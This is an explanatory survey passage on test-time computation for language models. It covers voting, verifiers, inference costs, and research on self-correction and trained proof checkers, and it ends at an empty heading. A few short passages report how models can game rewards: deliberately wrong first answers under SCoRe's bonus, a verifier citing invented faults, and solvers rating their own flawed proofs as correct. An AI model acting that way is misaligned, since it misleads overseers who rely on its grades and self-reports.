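Coverage is useful only if someone can pick out the correct sample. Majority voting, which Google researchers introduced for chains of thought in 2022 as "self-consistency", picks the most common final answer. This works when the wrong answers vary, but fails when the model gives one wrong answer more often than the correct one.

In this example, a model gives the right answer to a question with probability 0.40 and one particular wrong answer with probability 0.45. The remaining 0.15 is spread thinly over many other answers. In the following table, a random choice breaks ties in the vote.

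| Samples | Chance that at least one is right | Chance that the vote is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 99% | 43% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 29% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 4% |

When a model gives one wrong answer more often than the right one, voting across ten samples still helps slightly, because it removes the scattered errors. Beyond that, adding samples lowers the vote's accuracy toward zero, because the vote more reliably picks the most common answer. Coverage, the chance that at least one sample is correct, meanwhile approaches 100%. Someone who could check answers would need only a handful of samples to find a correct one.

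The benefit of voting varies between benchmarks. OpenAI reports that voting among 64 samples raised o1's accuracy by about nine points on AIME, but only from 77.3% to 78.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. On the biology questions in that set, accuracy fell from 69.2% to 68.4%, a difference small enough to be chance. Voting may help less on GPQA because its questions are multiple-choice, so wrong answers coincide more often than on AIME, where there are a thousand possible answers.

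The alternative is best-of-n selection, which scores each of n samples and keeps the best. OpenAI tested it on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, using a version of o1 further trained on programming. For each of the six problems, the system wrote many candidate programs and chose 50 to submit, the most the rules allowed, using the public tests, others it wrote itself, and a learned scoring function. It earned 213 points, whereas choosing at random would have earned 156 on average. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the model scored 362 without any selection, which was above the threshold for a gold medal.

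The model could write gold-medal programs, but the system couldn't reliably find them when it had only 50 submissions. With thousands of submissions, it could use the contest's grader to find them, but most real questions have no such grader.

A verifier, the program or model that judges the samples, adds a limit of its own if it sometimes accepts wrong answers. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out that software tests and model judges both do this, and that a larger sampling budget can't separate the false positives from the true ones. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability p, and the verifier accepts every right answer and a share f of the wrong ones. If the model keeps trying until the verifier accepts something, the chance that the accepted answer is right is

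p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

The chance that an accepted answer is right does not depend on the number of samples. If a verifier accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, and the model is right half the time, 99% of accepted answers are right. That falls to 67% if the model is right 2% of the time, and to 9% if it is right 0.1% of the time. Accepted answers are therefore least reliable on hard problems, where people most want to use many samples. A proof checker accepts almost no wrong answers, so sampling can continue for as long as the budget lasts. A better verifier accepts fewer wrong answers, which is a reason to train one specially.

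### When extra computation can replace a larger model

A developer who wants better answers can train a larger model or let the existing one use more computation per question. Snell and colleagues found that extra computation can make up for a model's smaller size on problems it already solves some of the time. For those problems, the choice depends largely on how many questions the model will answer, because the developer pays for training once but for inference on every question.

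Ord cites two estimates that matching the effect of 100 times as much training computation takes about 1,000 times as much inference computation. Suppose a model cost $100 million to train and each answer costs one cent. Training with 100 times as much computation would cost $10 billion. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, use the rule of thumb that computation per answer grows with the square root of training computation, so each answer from the larger model would cost about ten cents. Giving the small model 1,000 times as much computation per answer would cost $10 an answer. Including training, the two options would cost the same at about one billion answers.

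Extra inference is by far the cheaper option for a laboratory that wants one proof, while a larger model is cheaper for a chatbot that answers billions of routine questions. The number of answers at which the larger model becomes cheaper is very uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that cutting inference computation by a factor of ten takes between 10 and 100 times as much training computation. At that rate, extra training saves less and would take more answers to pay for itself.

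### Does the cost last?

Ord argues more broadly that reasoning models have moved much of the cost of AI progress from training to use. He says that in the first move from base models to reasoning models, reinforcement learning improved accuracy somewhat at a fixed reasoning chain length, but most of the gain came from chains about 30 times longer, which the training had taught the model to use productively. That training added perhaps 1% to the cost of building the model, while the longer chains made each answer about 30 times more expensive.

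Ord also thinks that developers cannot avoid this cost by doing more reinforcement learning. The line for training in OpenAI's o1 charts is half as steep as the line for inference, so a gain that takes 100 times as much inference would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Companies could afford such increases at first because they had started with very little reinforcement learning. But once a company spends as much on it as on pre-training, a tenfold increase makes the total training cost 5.5 times as large. Ord concluded in October 2025 that cheap gains from this source were nearly over. Models could still reason for longer, but he describes this as giving them more time, not more intelligence.

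Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that the extra cost of harder tasks is temporary, because the price of reaching any fixed level of performance falls quickly. Epoch, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, accepts that harder tasks often need more steps and that users pay for those steps each time. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same level. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell by a factor of only about three. Epoch very roughly estimates that such costs generally fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

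Epoch also doubts the factor of 10,000 for reinforcement learning, which Ord had to estimate from a few points on charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis. In smaller experiments, a newer training method's curve was more than twice as steep as an older one's, so reinforcement learning may have become more efficient since o1. These doubts weaken Ord's estimate, but the leading companies publish too few training curves to replace it.

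The most systematic price data come from Gundlach and colleagues. For dates from April 2024 to November 2025, they multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest listed price for those tokens. They then estimated how fast the price of a given score fell among the models that offered the best value at the time.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price for a fixed score | 90% confidence interval |
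|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The software data are too thin to show that prices fell, because they do not rule out a factor below 1, which would mean a rise. On GPQA Diamond, the price of reaching the highest scores fell by a factor of about 31 a year, and the price of reaching the lowest by a factor of only 1.7. After allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a fall by a factor of about three a year to better algorithms.

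They also found that the price of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. This can happen even while tokens get cheaper. If tokens become 10 times cheaper but the next small improvement needs 100 times as many, the new record costs 10 times as much as the old one.

On GPQA Diamond, about half of the progress among the best-value models disappears when the researchers hold price constant. The share is much smaller on the other two benchmarks. This partly supports Ord, but it is only a statistical association. Among the seven models that set new records on GPQA Diamond, holding price constant makes no difference to the trend, though seven models are too few to be conclusive.

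Part of the dispute is about what counts as a rise in cost. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, notes in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that a model may use more computation because it now completes larger tasks, just as a person charges more for a week's work than for an hour's. The worrying case is when the cost rises relative to what a person would charge for the same task. Redwood thinks most recent progress probably doesn't depend on that kind of increase.

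METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, reports the length of task an agent can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord divided the agent's cost for such tasks by this human time to get an hourly rate. Each model's lowest rate ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 to $40 for o3, compared with about $120 for a human software engineer. Rates were much higher near the limit of what a model could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350.

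Models that could handle longer tasks also tended to have higher hourly rates. Ord reasonably calls this moderate evidence, since he had few models to compare and METR's price estimates for some OpenAI models may have been several times too high. The essay also compares models that were new or recent at the time, so it provides little evidence about how fast the price of a given task falls afterwards.

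New records in 2026, such as Astra's, don't settle the argument. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord* (2026), Ord wrote that benchmarks which ignore cost might barely reflect the problem he describes, and that METR's figures could keep rising partly because of higher spending.

The data so far suggest that someone who always wants the best model pays more each year, while someone who can wait a year or two gets the same level of performance for a fraction of the price. A shortage of computing hardware would widen this difference. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that a shortage would raise the price of the most capable models and move everyday users to smaller ones, which are improving fast enough to match today's best models soon.

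## Can a model correct its own mistakes when it is only asked to look again?

A model that reviews its own answers corrects some mistakes but also changes some correct answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy can rise or fall. The large gains claimed in 2023 came mostly from improvements in style, or from tests in which software checked the model's answer and gave it the result. Newer tests have shown gains without such feedback, mainly on tasks where answers are easy to check and for models that often get the first answer wrong.

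### The first review loops

*Self-Refine* asks the model for feedback that names a specific fault and a concrete change. In one example, a program added the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. The model's feedback was that this was slow and that the formula N(N + 1)/2 would be better, and the revised program used it. Each revision prompt includes all the earlier drafts and feedback, and the cycle of feedback and revision runs at most four times.

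The biggest gains were in tasks where quality is partly a matter of taste. In blind comparisons, judges preferred GPT-4's revised chat responses 74.6% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, no model gained more than 0.2 points. For 94% of its solutions, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. When an outside source told the model which answers were wrong, the gain rose above five points. This suggests that the models had more trouble finding their mistakes than fixing them.

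*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) gives the model a memory of its failed attempts. After each failure, the model writes a short explanation of what went wrong, and the next attempt starts with up to three of these notes in its prompt. With this method, GPT-4 solved 91% of the problems in a programming benchmark, compared with 80% without it. An agent using the method completed 130 of 134 household tasks in a text-based game. Accuracy rose by 20 points on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles.

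### How correct answers leaked into the tests

On HotpotQA, software compared each Reflexion answer with the correct one and told the model whether it had succeeded. The model never saw the correct answer, but it retried only the questions it had got wrong, so it could not replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Shinn and colleagues disclosed this procedure, which tests retrying with external feedback that most users don't have.

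In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated this kind of test with and without the correct labels. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and answered again using its own feedback, for up to two rounds. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model and benchmark | First answer | Review with correct labels | Two rounds without labels |
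|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Every gain from self-correction became a loss when the labels were removed. With labels, even random guessing can look like self-correction. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so a program could replace GPT-3.5's wrong answers with random guesses among the remaining options, stop when it hit the right one, and reach about 88% accuracy after two rounds. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% by self-correcting with labels.

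Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not reliably judge their own reasoning. On CommonsenseQA, many wrong options are loosely relevant to the question, and the request for a review may have pushed GPT-3.5 towards one of them. The size of the loss also depended on the prompt's wording. When a prompt asked GPT-4-Turbo to verify its answer and explain, accuracy ended half a point lower on each of two benchmarks, a difference of one question out of the 200 tested. The results are therefore better evidence that review failed to help than that it always does harm.

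Some earlier gains from self-review had come from weak first prompts. One Self-Refine task was to write text using 20 to 30 given words, but the first prompt didn't clearly state that every word had to appear. ChatGPT used 44% of the words at first and 67% after revision. Huang and colleagues put the missing requirement in the first prompt, and a version of the same model used 81.8% without any review. Adding the Self-Refine loop lowered the figure to 75.1%.

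Other comparisons did not account for the extra answers generated. When several copies of GPT-3.5 debated GSM8K problems, they reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses per problem. A majority vote among nine independent responses reached 88.2%.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveys research on self-correction and argues that unfair comparisons inflated many positive results. The survey found no study in which a model improved its answers on general tasks using only feedback it was prompted to write. It concludes that self-correction can work on a few unusually suitable tasks, or with reliable external feedback or large-scale training.

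### Repairs minus losses

Review can change accuracy in only two ways, so

change in accuracy = share of answers turned from wrong to right − share turned from right to wrong

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) report how often five recent models changed wrong answers to right ones, and right answers to wrong ones, when they reviewed their work without tools or access to the correct answers. On satisfiability problems, which require choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause in a long logical formula holds, Mistral Large changed 32.5% of all its answers from wrong to right and 2.1% from right to wrong. This raised its accuracy from 34.6% to 65.0%. On the multiple-choice questions in BBEH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. Its accuracy fell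 by only half a percentage point, although the review changed the outcome on about a quarter of the questions.

Whether the repairs outweigh the losses also depends on the starting accuracy. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, a September study of 29 models with freely available weights, measures both the share of wrong answers that review repairs, r, and the share of right answers that it ruins, d. Review breaks even when the starting accuracy is

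p = r / (r + d)

A model that starts above this accuracy becomes less accurate if it reviews every answer. The table applies this threshold to the two cases from Stav and colleagues and to two from Zhang. BoolQ is a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

| Model and task | Right at first | Wrong answers repaired (r) | Right answers ruined (d) | Break-even accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
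| Mistral Large, satisfiability | 35% | 50% | 6% | 89% | +30.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35% | 20% | 38% | 34% | −0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17% | 35% | 19% | 65% | +25.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ | 89% | 35% | 5% | 87% | −1.1 |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers, and the larger one changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones. The larger model still lost accuracy because it had so few wrong answers to correct. If a model already answers 95% of questions correctly, the share of wrong answers it corrects must be 19 times the share of right answers it changes to wrong ones to keep its accuracy from falling.

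The smaller Llama's gain is poor evidence about a model answering at its best, because its starting score of 17% on school word problems is suspiciously low. A Llama model of the same version and size scored about 40% on harder competition problems in another 2026 study. Review lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning, but Zhang could check the original paired answers for only two of these 82 combinations of model and task.

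The wording of the review instruction affects how often models correct wrong answers and how often they abandon right ones. Zhang gave 11 models five versions of the instruction on BoolQ, starting from the same first answers. Average accuracy fell with all five, but least with a neutral instruction to double-check. When the instruction pushed models to switch answers, they changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

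### Where a second look helps

Stav and colleagues expected review to work best where a model can check an answer against explicit conditions. For example, finding values that satisfy a long formula is hard, but checking proposed values only requires going through the clauses one by one. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after review. They used the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

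| Model | Satisfiability | BBEH, written answers | BBEH, multiple choice | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 17.0 → 25.7 | 27.8 → 26.5 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 16.5 → 23.5 |
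| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 80.9 → 82.3 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

Two other language models rated the 23 kinds of BBEH task for how easy their answers are to verify and how much reasoning they need. The average gain from review tended to be larger on tasks with higher ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.65 for verifiability and 0.54 for reasoning. Review raised scores by 16.2 points on zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out who owns what from a list of clues, and lowered them by 4.3 points on movie recommendations, which were rated low on both measures. Nearly all the correlations were weaker for individual models, although Claude Haiku 4.5's gains had a correlation of 0.68 with verifiability. Only half of the correlations for individual models were statistically significant.

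Gemini Pro, the strongest model, gained the least on average across these tests. It made fewer mistakes on most of them, and Stav and colleagues suggest that it may already correct itself while reasoning. The Gemini Pro results come from two models. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro Preview partway through the study, so the remaining tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, used Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The word game Codenames has no clear standard for a correct answer. A player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words on the board. When asked to review its clue, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced it in almost 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models replaced their clues less often, and their scores rose.

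The satisfiability results have a weakness that Huang and colleagues would recognise. The first prompt asks for values that satisfy every clause, while the review prompt also tells the model to check each clause in turn and explains how. The review prompt therefore gives better instructions for finding an answer, although it adds no information about the answer itself. A fair test would put the same instructions in the first prompt.

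Stav and colleagues also didn't compare review with fresh samples that used the same amount of computation, though some arithmetic can partly fill the gap. If fresh attempts are as accurate on average as Mistral Large's first answers, two attempts per problem would include a correct one for at most 57% of the problems, since 1 − 0.654² is 0.57. Mistral Large scored 65% after review, so a second try alone cannot explain the gain, although longer answers or the better instructions might. The corresponding limits are 94% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 95% for DeepSeek V3.1 and 85% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, all slightly above their scores after review. For these models, two fresh attempts and a simple program to check the clauses might therefore have done as well. Without that comparison, the results can't establish that review extended the models' reach.

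### Review after a long chain of thought

Reasoning models usually do some checking before they answer, so a separate review might find less. Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Critique*, ran one round of Self-Refine and Reflexion on five tasks, including two years of the AIME mathematics exam. Average accuracy for OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 73% to 70% with Self-Refine and 72% with Reflexion. For DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, it fell from 69% to 61% with Self-Refine and 55% with Reflexion.

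The largest losses in accuracy came in the Game of 24, where solutions are easy to check, so easy checking may not be enough for self-review to help. A player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24, and checking a solution takes one short calculation. Self-Refine cut DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 84.7% to 52.0%. Another review method cut o3-mini's from 86.7% to exactly zero, which looks more like a fault in how answers were formatted or scored than bad judgement by the model. Some of R1's loss may have the same cause.

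Wan and colleagues also tested a rival method of their own, in which the model restates the problem as a general template, with its variables and constraints, before solving it again. This raised o3-mini's average to 78% and R1's to 72%. If other groups confirm the result, it would suggest that going back to the problem is safer than searching an answer for faults.

The results for Zhang's reasoning models fit the break-even account better. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 started at 79.5% on GSM8K and gained 6.5 points after reviewing its answers. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus started at 92.5%, corrected 27 wrong answers and replaced 31 correct answers with wrong ones. Zhang's study leaves out the leading commercial models, so it provides no direct evidence about those in use in late 2026.

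### Changes of course inside a chain of thought

A reasoning model may also reconsider without being asked, often with a phrase such as "wait, let me check". DeepSeek's researchers called one such passage, from an early version of R1, an "aha moment". In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) tested whether these moments coincide with better answers. They used reinforcement learning to train models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights and collected more than a million chains of thought at different points in training. They then used GPT-4o to mark the chains in which a model switched to a different approach.

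| Model and task | Chains with a change of course | Accuracy without a change | Accuracy with a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, cryptic crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, mathematics | 2.7% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Rush Hour puzzles | 14.3% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |

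For the smallest model, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also report an overall accuracy of 2.6% when it changed course and 16.4% when it did not. This comparison is misleading because more than four-fifths of the changes came from Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle that the model almost never solved, whether or not it changed course.

The mathematics results are more informative, but they don't show that changing course does harm. A model has more reason to change its approach when a problem is hard or its first attempt is going badly. When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro compared chains on the same problem, the 18-point gap for the smallest model shrank to about eight points. The remaining gap could partly exist because only the chains already in trouble changed direction. On crosswords, the apparent benefit was no longer statistically significant when they compared chains on the same puzzle.

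The count also leaves out some kinds of self-correction. GPT-4o could mark a chain as changing course only if it contained a cue such as "wait" or "actually", and rechecking a sum while keeping the same plan did not qualify. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro also studied DeepSeek-R1, but they give its rate of changes as 4.96% in one place and at most 0.25% in another, so their evidence is mainly about small models. In those models, dramatic changes of plan are rare and usually accompany wrong answers.

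Prompting the smallest model to reconsider worked better. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro ran it a second time with an added sentence saying that it needed to reconsider and think step by step. Its accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Out of 320,000 answers, it corrected 50,574 that had been wrong and spoiled 23,500 that had been right. Replacing each answer with a fresh sample would have left accuracy about the same, so the added sentence did help. But a model that started above about 51% accuracy would have become worse if it had corrected the same share of its wrong answers and spoiled the same share of its right ones.

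The gains were larger for answers the model was most uncertain about, measured by how widely it spread its probabilities over possible next tokens. A system could therefore ask for a review only when the first answer looks doubtful. Zhang tried this with a small program that used signals such as the model's confidence to choose which answers to review. For a Qwen model on BoolQ, reviewing every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while reviewing only the selected ones raised it to 86.0%. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the test's independence can't be confirmed without some missing records. The selection program had also learned from questions with known answers, so the whole system depended on outside information even though the model's review did not.

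## What do trained checkers and outside feedback add to self-review?

Self-review becomes much more reliable when developers train a model to judge answers or give it outside information. Trained checkers have helped models reach gold-medal scores in mathematics competitions, and a proof assistant can confirm a proof with almost no risk of error. But a flawed checker can reward bad work, and many models fail to act on feedback even when it is correct and complete.

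### When checking is easier than solving

These methods work best where checking an answer is easier than finding one, as it is for satisfiability problems. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this advantage in language models with the generation-verification gap:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

Here f is the model that writes the answers, g is the model that checks them, and J(f) is the average accuracy of f's answers. The checker gives each answer a score, û_g, and w turns the score into a weight. In the simplest case, w keeps only the answers that score above a threshold. The gap is then the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of all answers.

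Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and, when it checks its own answers, accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it keeps 36 right ones and 18 wrong ones, so two-thirds of the kept answers are right. The gap between that and the original 40% is about 27 points. If the model accepted right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap would be zero.

Song and colleagues drew 128 answers per question from base models of the time, had each model score its own answers, and filtered out those with low scores. On trivia questions, the largest Qwen-2 model was 41% accurate, and filtering changed this by less than a percentage point. On small sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the same model's accuracy from 9% to 26%. The smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing on sudoku, although solutions are easy to check. Song and colleagues suggest that these models had seen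 few examples of sudoku checking in training and could not reason well enough to check solutions without them. On school mathematics, filtering improved the accuracy of medium and large models if they reasoned before giving a score, but generally did not help the smallest models.

The gap also grows when the checker is stronger and shrinks when the solver is stronger, because a stronger solver's remaining mistakes are harder to spot. A solver that keeps improving can therefore become too good for its checker to help.

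In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models could tell whether a statement of a fact was true before they could produce the fact, and later training on unrelated facts damaged recall more than recognition. These findings qualify the earlier trivia result but are compatible with its near-zero gap, because filtering can't help a model that recognises the right answer but never writes it. When Davidson and colleagues changed a fact, however, recognition was less reliable than recall, as the models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and the new one as true.

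Song and colleagues also tried to make the gain permanent by training models on their own filtered answers. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, regardless of model size. Accuracy with a few samples rose, but with many samples the models solved fewer problems than before, so the training had made them more reliable while somewhat narrowing the range of problems they could solve.

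### Training a model to revise

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind developed a method called SCoRe, described in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. They first tried plain fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples of good corrections. The table gives results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, a set of competition problems, as percentages of all problems.

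| Training | First answer right | Right after review | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Its own successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| The same, plus right answers left alone | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| The same, plus right answers left alone | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
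| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Fine-tuning failed for two reasons. The training examples contained mistakes the model had made before training. As training went on, the model got better at correcting those mistakes but worse at correcting the new ones it made. It also learned to change its answers very little, and in one case it never changed a right answer to a wrong one or a wrong answer to a right one.

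Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts solves the first problem but not the second. Ordinary training led the model to give its best answer first and then leave it alone, which can earn the same reward on the training problems as improving the answer on review.

SCoRe discourages this habit in two stages. In the first, the model earns a reward for a right second answer, with a penalty if its first answers drift from those of the original model. This teaches it to treat the two attempts differently. In the second stage, both answers earn rewards, and the second also earns a bonus:

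bonus = α × (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive number, ideally above 1. Correcting a wrong answer earns the bonus, changing a right answer to a wrong one incurs a penalty of the same size, and leaving correctness unchanged adds nothing. With α above 1, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns more in total than two right answers, so in principle a model could increase its reward by giving a wrong first answer. The results show little sign of this. First-answer accuracy improved on MATH and fell by about one point on HumanEval, a programming benchmark.

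Kumar and colleagues report that self-correction lowered a model's accuracy on MATH by 11.2 points before SCoRe training and raised it by 4.4 points afterward. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and the model fixed only slightly more wrong answers than before. On HumanEval, it did learn to fix wrong answers, and review raised its accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6%.

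Reviewing solutions also used computation better than drawing more of them. With a budget of 32 solutions per problem, drawing all 32 and taking a majority vote raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while drawing 16, revising each once and then voting raised it by 10.5 points. Kumar and colleagues trained only one round of revision, so the gains might not continue with further rounds.

### Training a checker alongside the solver

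SCoRe needs known answers during training, though not afterwards. A proof has no final number to compare with an answer key, and even when a problem does have one, a model can reach it through bad reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a checker, or verifier, for proofs in ordinary language.

Researchers collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to grade a sample. A complete proof got 1, a sound one with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. The researchers then trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and grade it. Its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the mathematician's grade and s′ is the verifier's.

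This reward had a loophole, because the verifier could give a bad proof the right grade but list faults that did not exist. Experts therefore graded the verifier's criticisms as well, and the researchers trained a second checker, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the faults were real and justified the grade. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by this second score. The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades did not become less accurate. But the quality scores came from the meta-verifier, so they are weaker evidence than new expert ratings would have been.

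The solver came next. Shao and colleagues had noticed that a model asked to write a proof and review it in one response tended to call it correct, even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They made the solver grade its own proof and used this reward:

R = 0.76 × R_proof + 0.24 × R_review

R_proof is the verifier's grade for the proof. R_review is high if the solver's grade for its own proof matches the verifier's and the solver's criticisms are accurate. A worthless proof receives a reward of up to 0.24 if the solver identifies the faults, and zero if the solver grades the proof as perfect.

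As the solver improved, its mistakes became harder to find. The researchers had the verifier review each new proof several times, while the meta-verifier checked the reported faults. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the reviews that gave the lowest grade, the proof received that grade. If no review found a genuine fault, the proof received a 1. The researchers sent unclear cases to experts or left them out. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human grading entirely.

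The finished model both writes and checks proofs. For the hardest problems, it starts with 64 proofs and reviews each one 64 times. It then revises each of the 64 best proofs eight times, using a different review each time, and repeats the process for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passes all 64 reviews. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human. Experts graded these proofs after the contests. When the model failed to solve a problem, it could usually identify the real faults in its proof, which models had done poorly when they were only prompted to review their own work.

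A similar system took part in the 2026 IMO itself. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, combined three versions of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and used no proof assistant or other tools. The system wrote up to 384 proofs of each problem in the first round and judged each proof 16 times. It then revised the best ones for up to seven more rounds, stopping early if it judged a proof complete all 16 times. Official graders gave it 30 points out of 42, one above the gold-medal cutoff, with full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two.

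The team left the search running after the deadline. After almost eight and a half hours, it produced a new solution to Problem 6, which independent mathematicians scored 4 out of 7. Sampling from a second version of the model solved problems that the first could not, while doubling the attempts from one version added little. So sampling from different models may help a system solve more problems than making extra attempts with one model.

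Some of the benefit comes from the cycle of writing, checking and revising rather than from special training. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes a pipeline that used existing models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 to solve five of the six 2025 IMO problems, far more than those models solved without it. Google DeepMind's Aletheia applies the same cycle to research problems.

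### Feedback from outside the model

A trained checker is also a language model, so it can make the same mistakes as the model whose work it checks. Unit tests avoid this by running a program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. A failed test gives the model a concrete error to work from. A passed test shows only that the program works on that input, so a program that crashes on an empty list can pass every test if none of them includes one. Similarly, a calculator or search engine can return a correct result for the wrong question.

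Proof assistants such as Lean offer a much stronger guarantee. The user writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language as exact as a programming language. In Lean, the theorem is a type, which specifies what would count as a proof, and the proof is an expression that must have that type. A small program called the kernel checks that it does, so every step has to follow from the rules of logic, the axioms, the definitions and the theorems already proved.

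To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, a model has to supply a number that gives the sum when doubled. If the two numbers are 2m and 2n, that number is m + n, and Lean's kernel confirms that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). If the model supplies m × n instead, Lean rejects the step and reports what remains to be proved, and the model can try again.

People and models usually write commands called tactics, which fill in the details automatically. A faulty tactic can't make Lean accept a bad proof, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic produces. For the same reason, it doesn't matter how unreliable the model is, as long as it eventually finds a proof that passes.

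Lean does not check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. A model that leaves out a condition or gets a definition wrong may prove an easier theorem than the intended one. Someone has to read the statement and its definitions, which is usually much less work than reading the proof. Lean also lets users add axioms and leave placeholders for missing steps, so whoever runs the check has to look for these. With those precautions, a long proof by an AI system needs little further checking. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that OpenAI supplied Lean certificates with its August 2026 results on ten open problems.

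### Correct feedback that models fail to use

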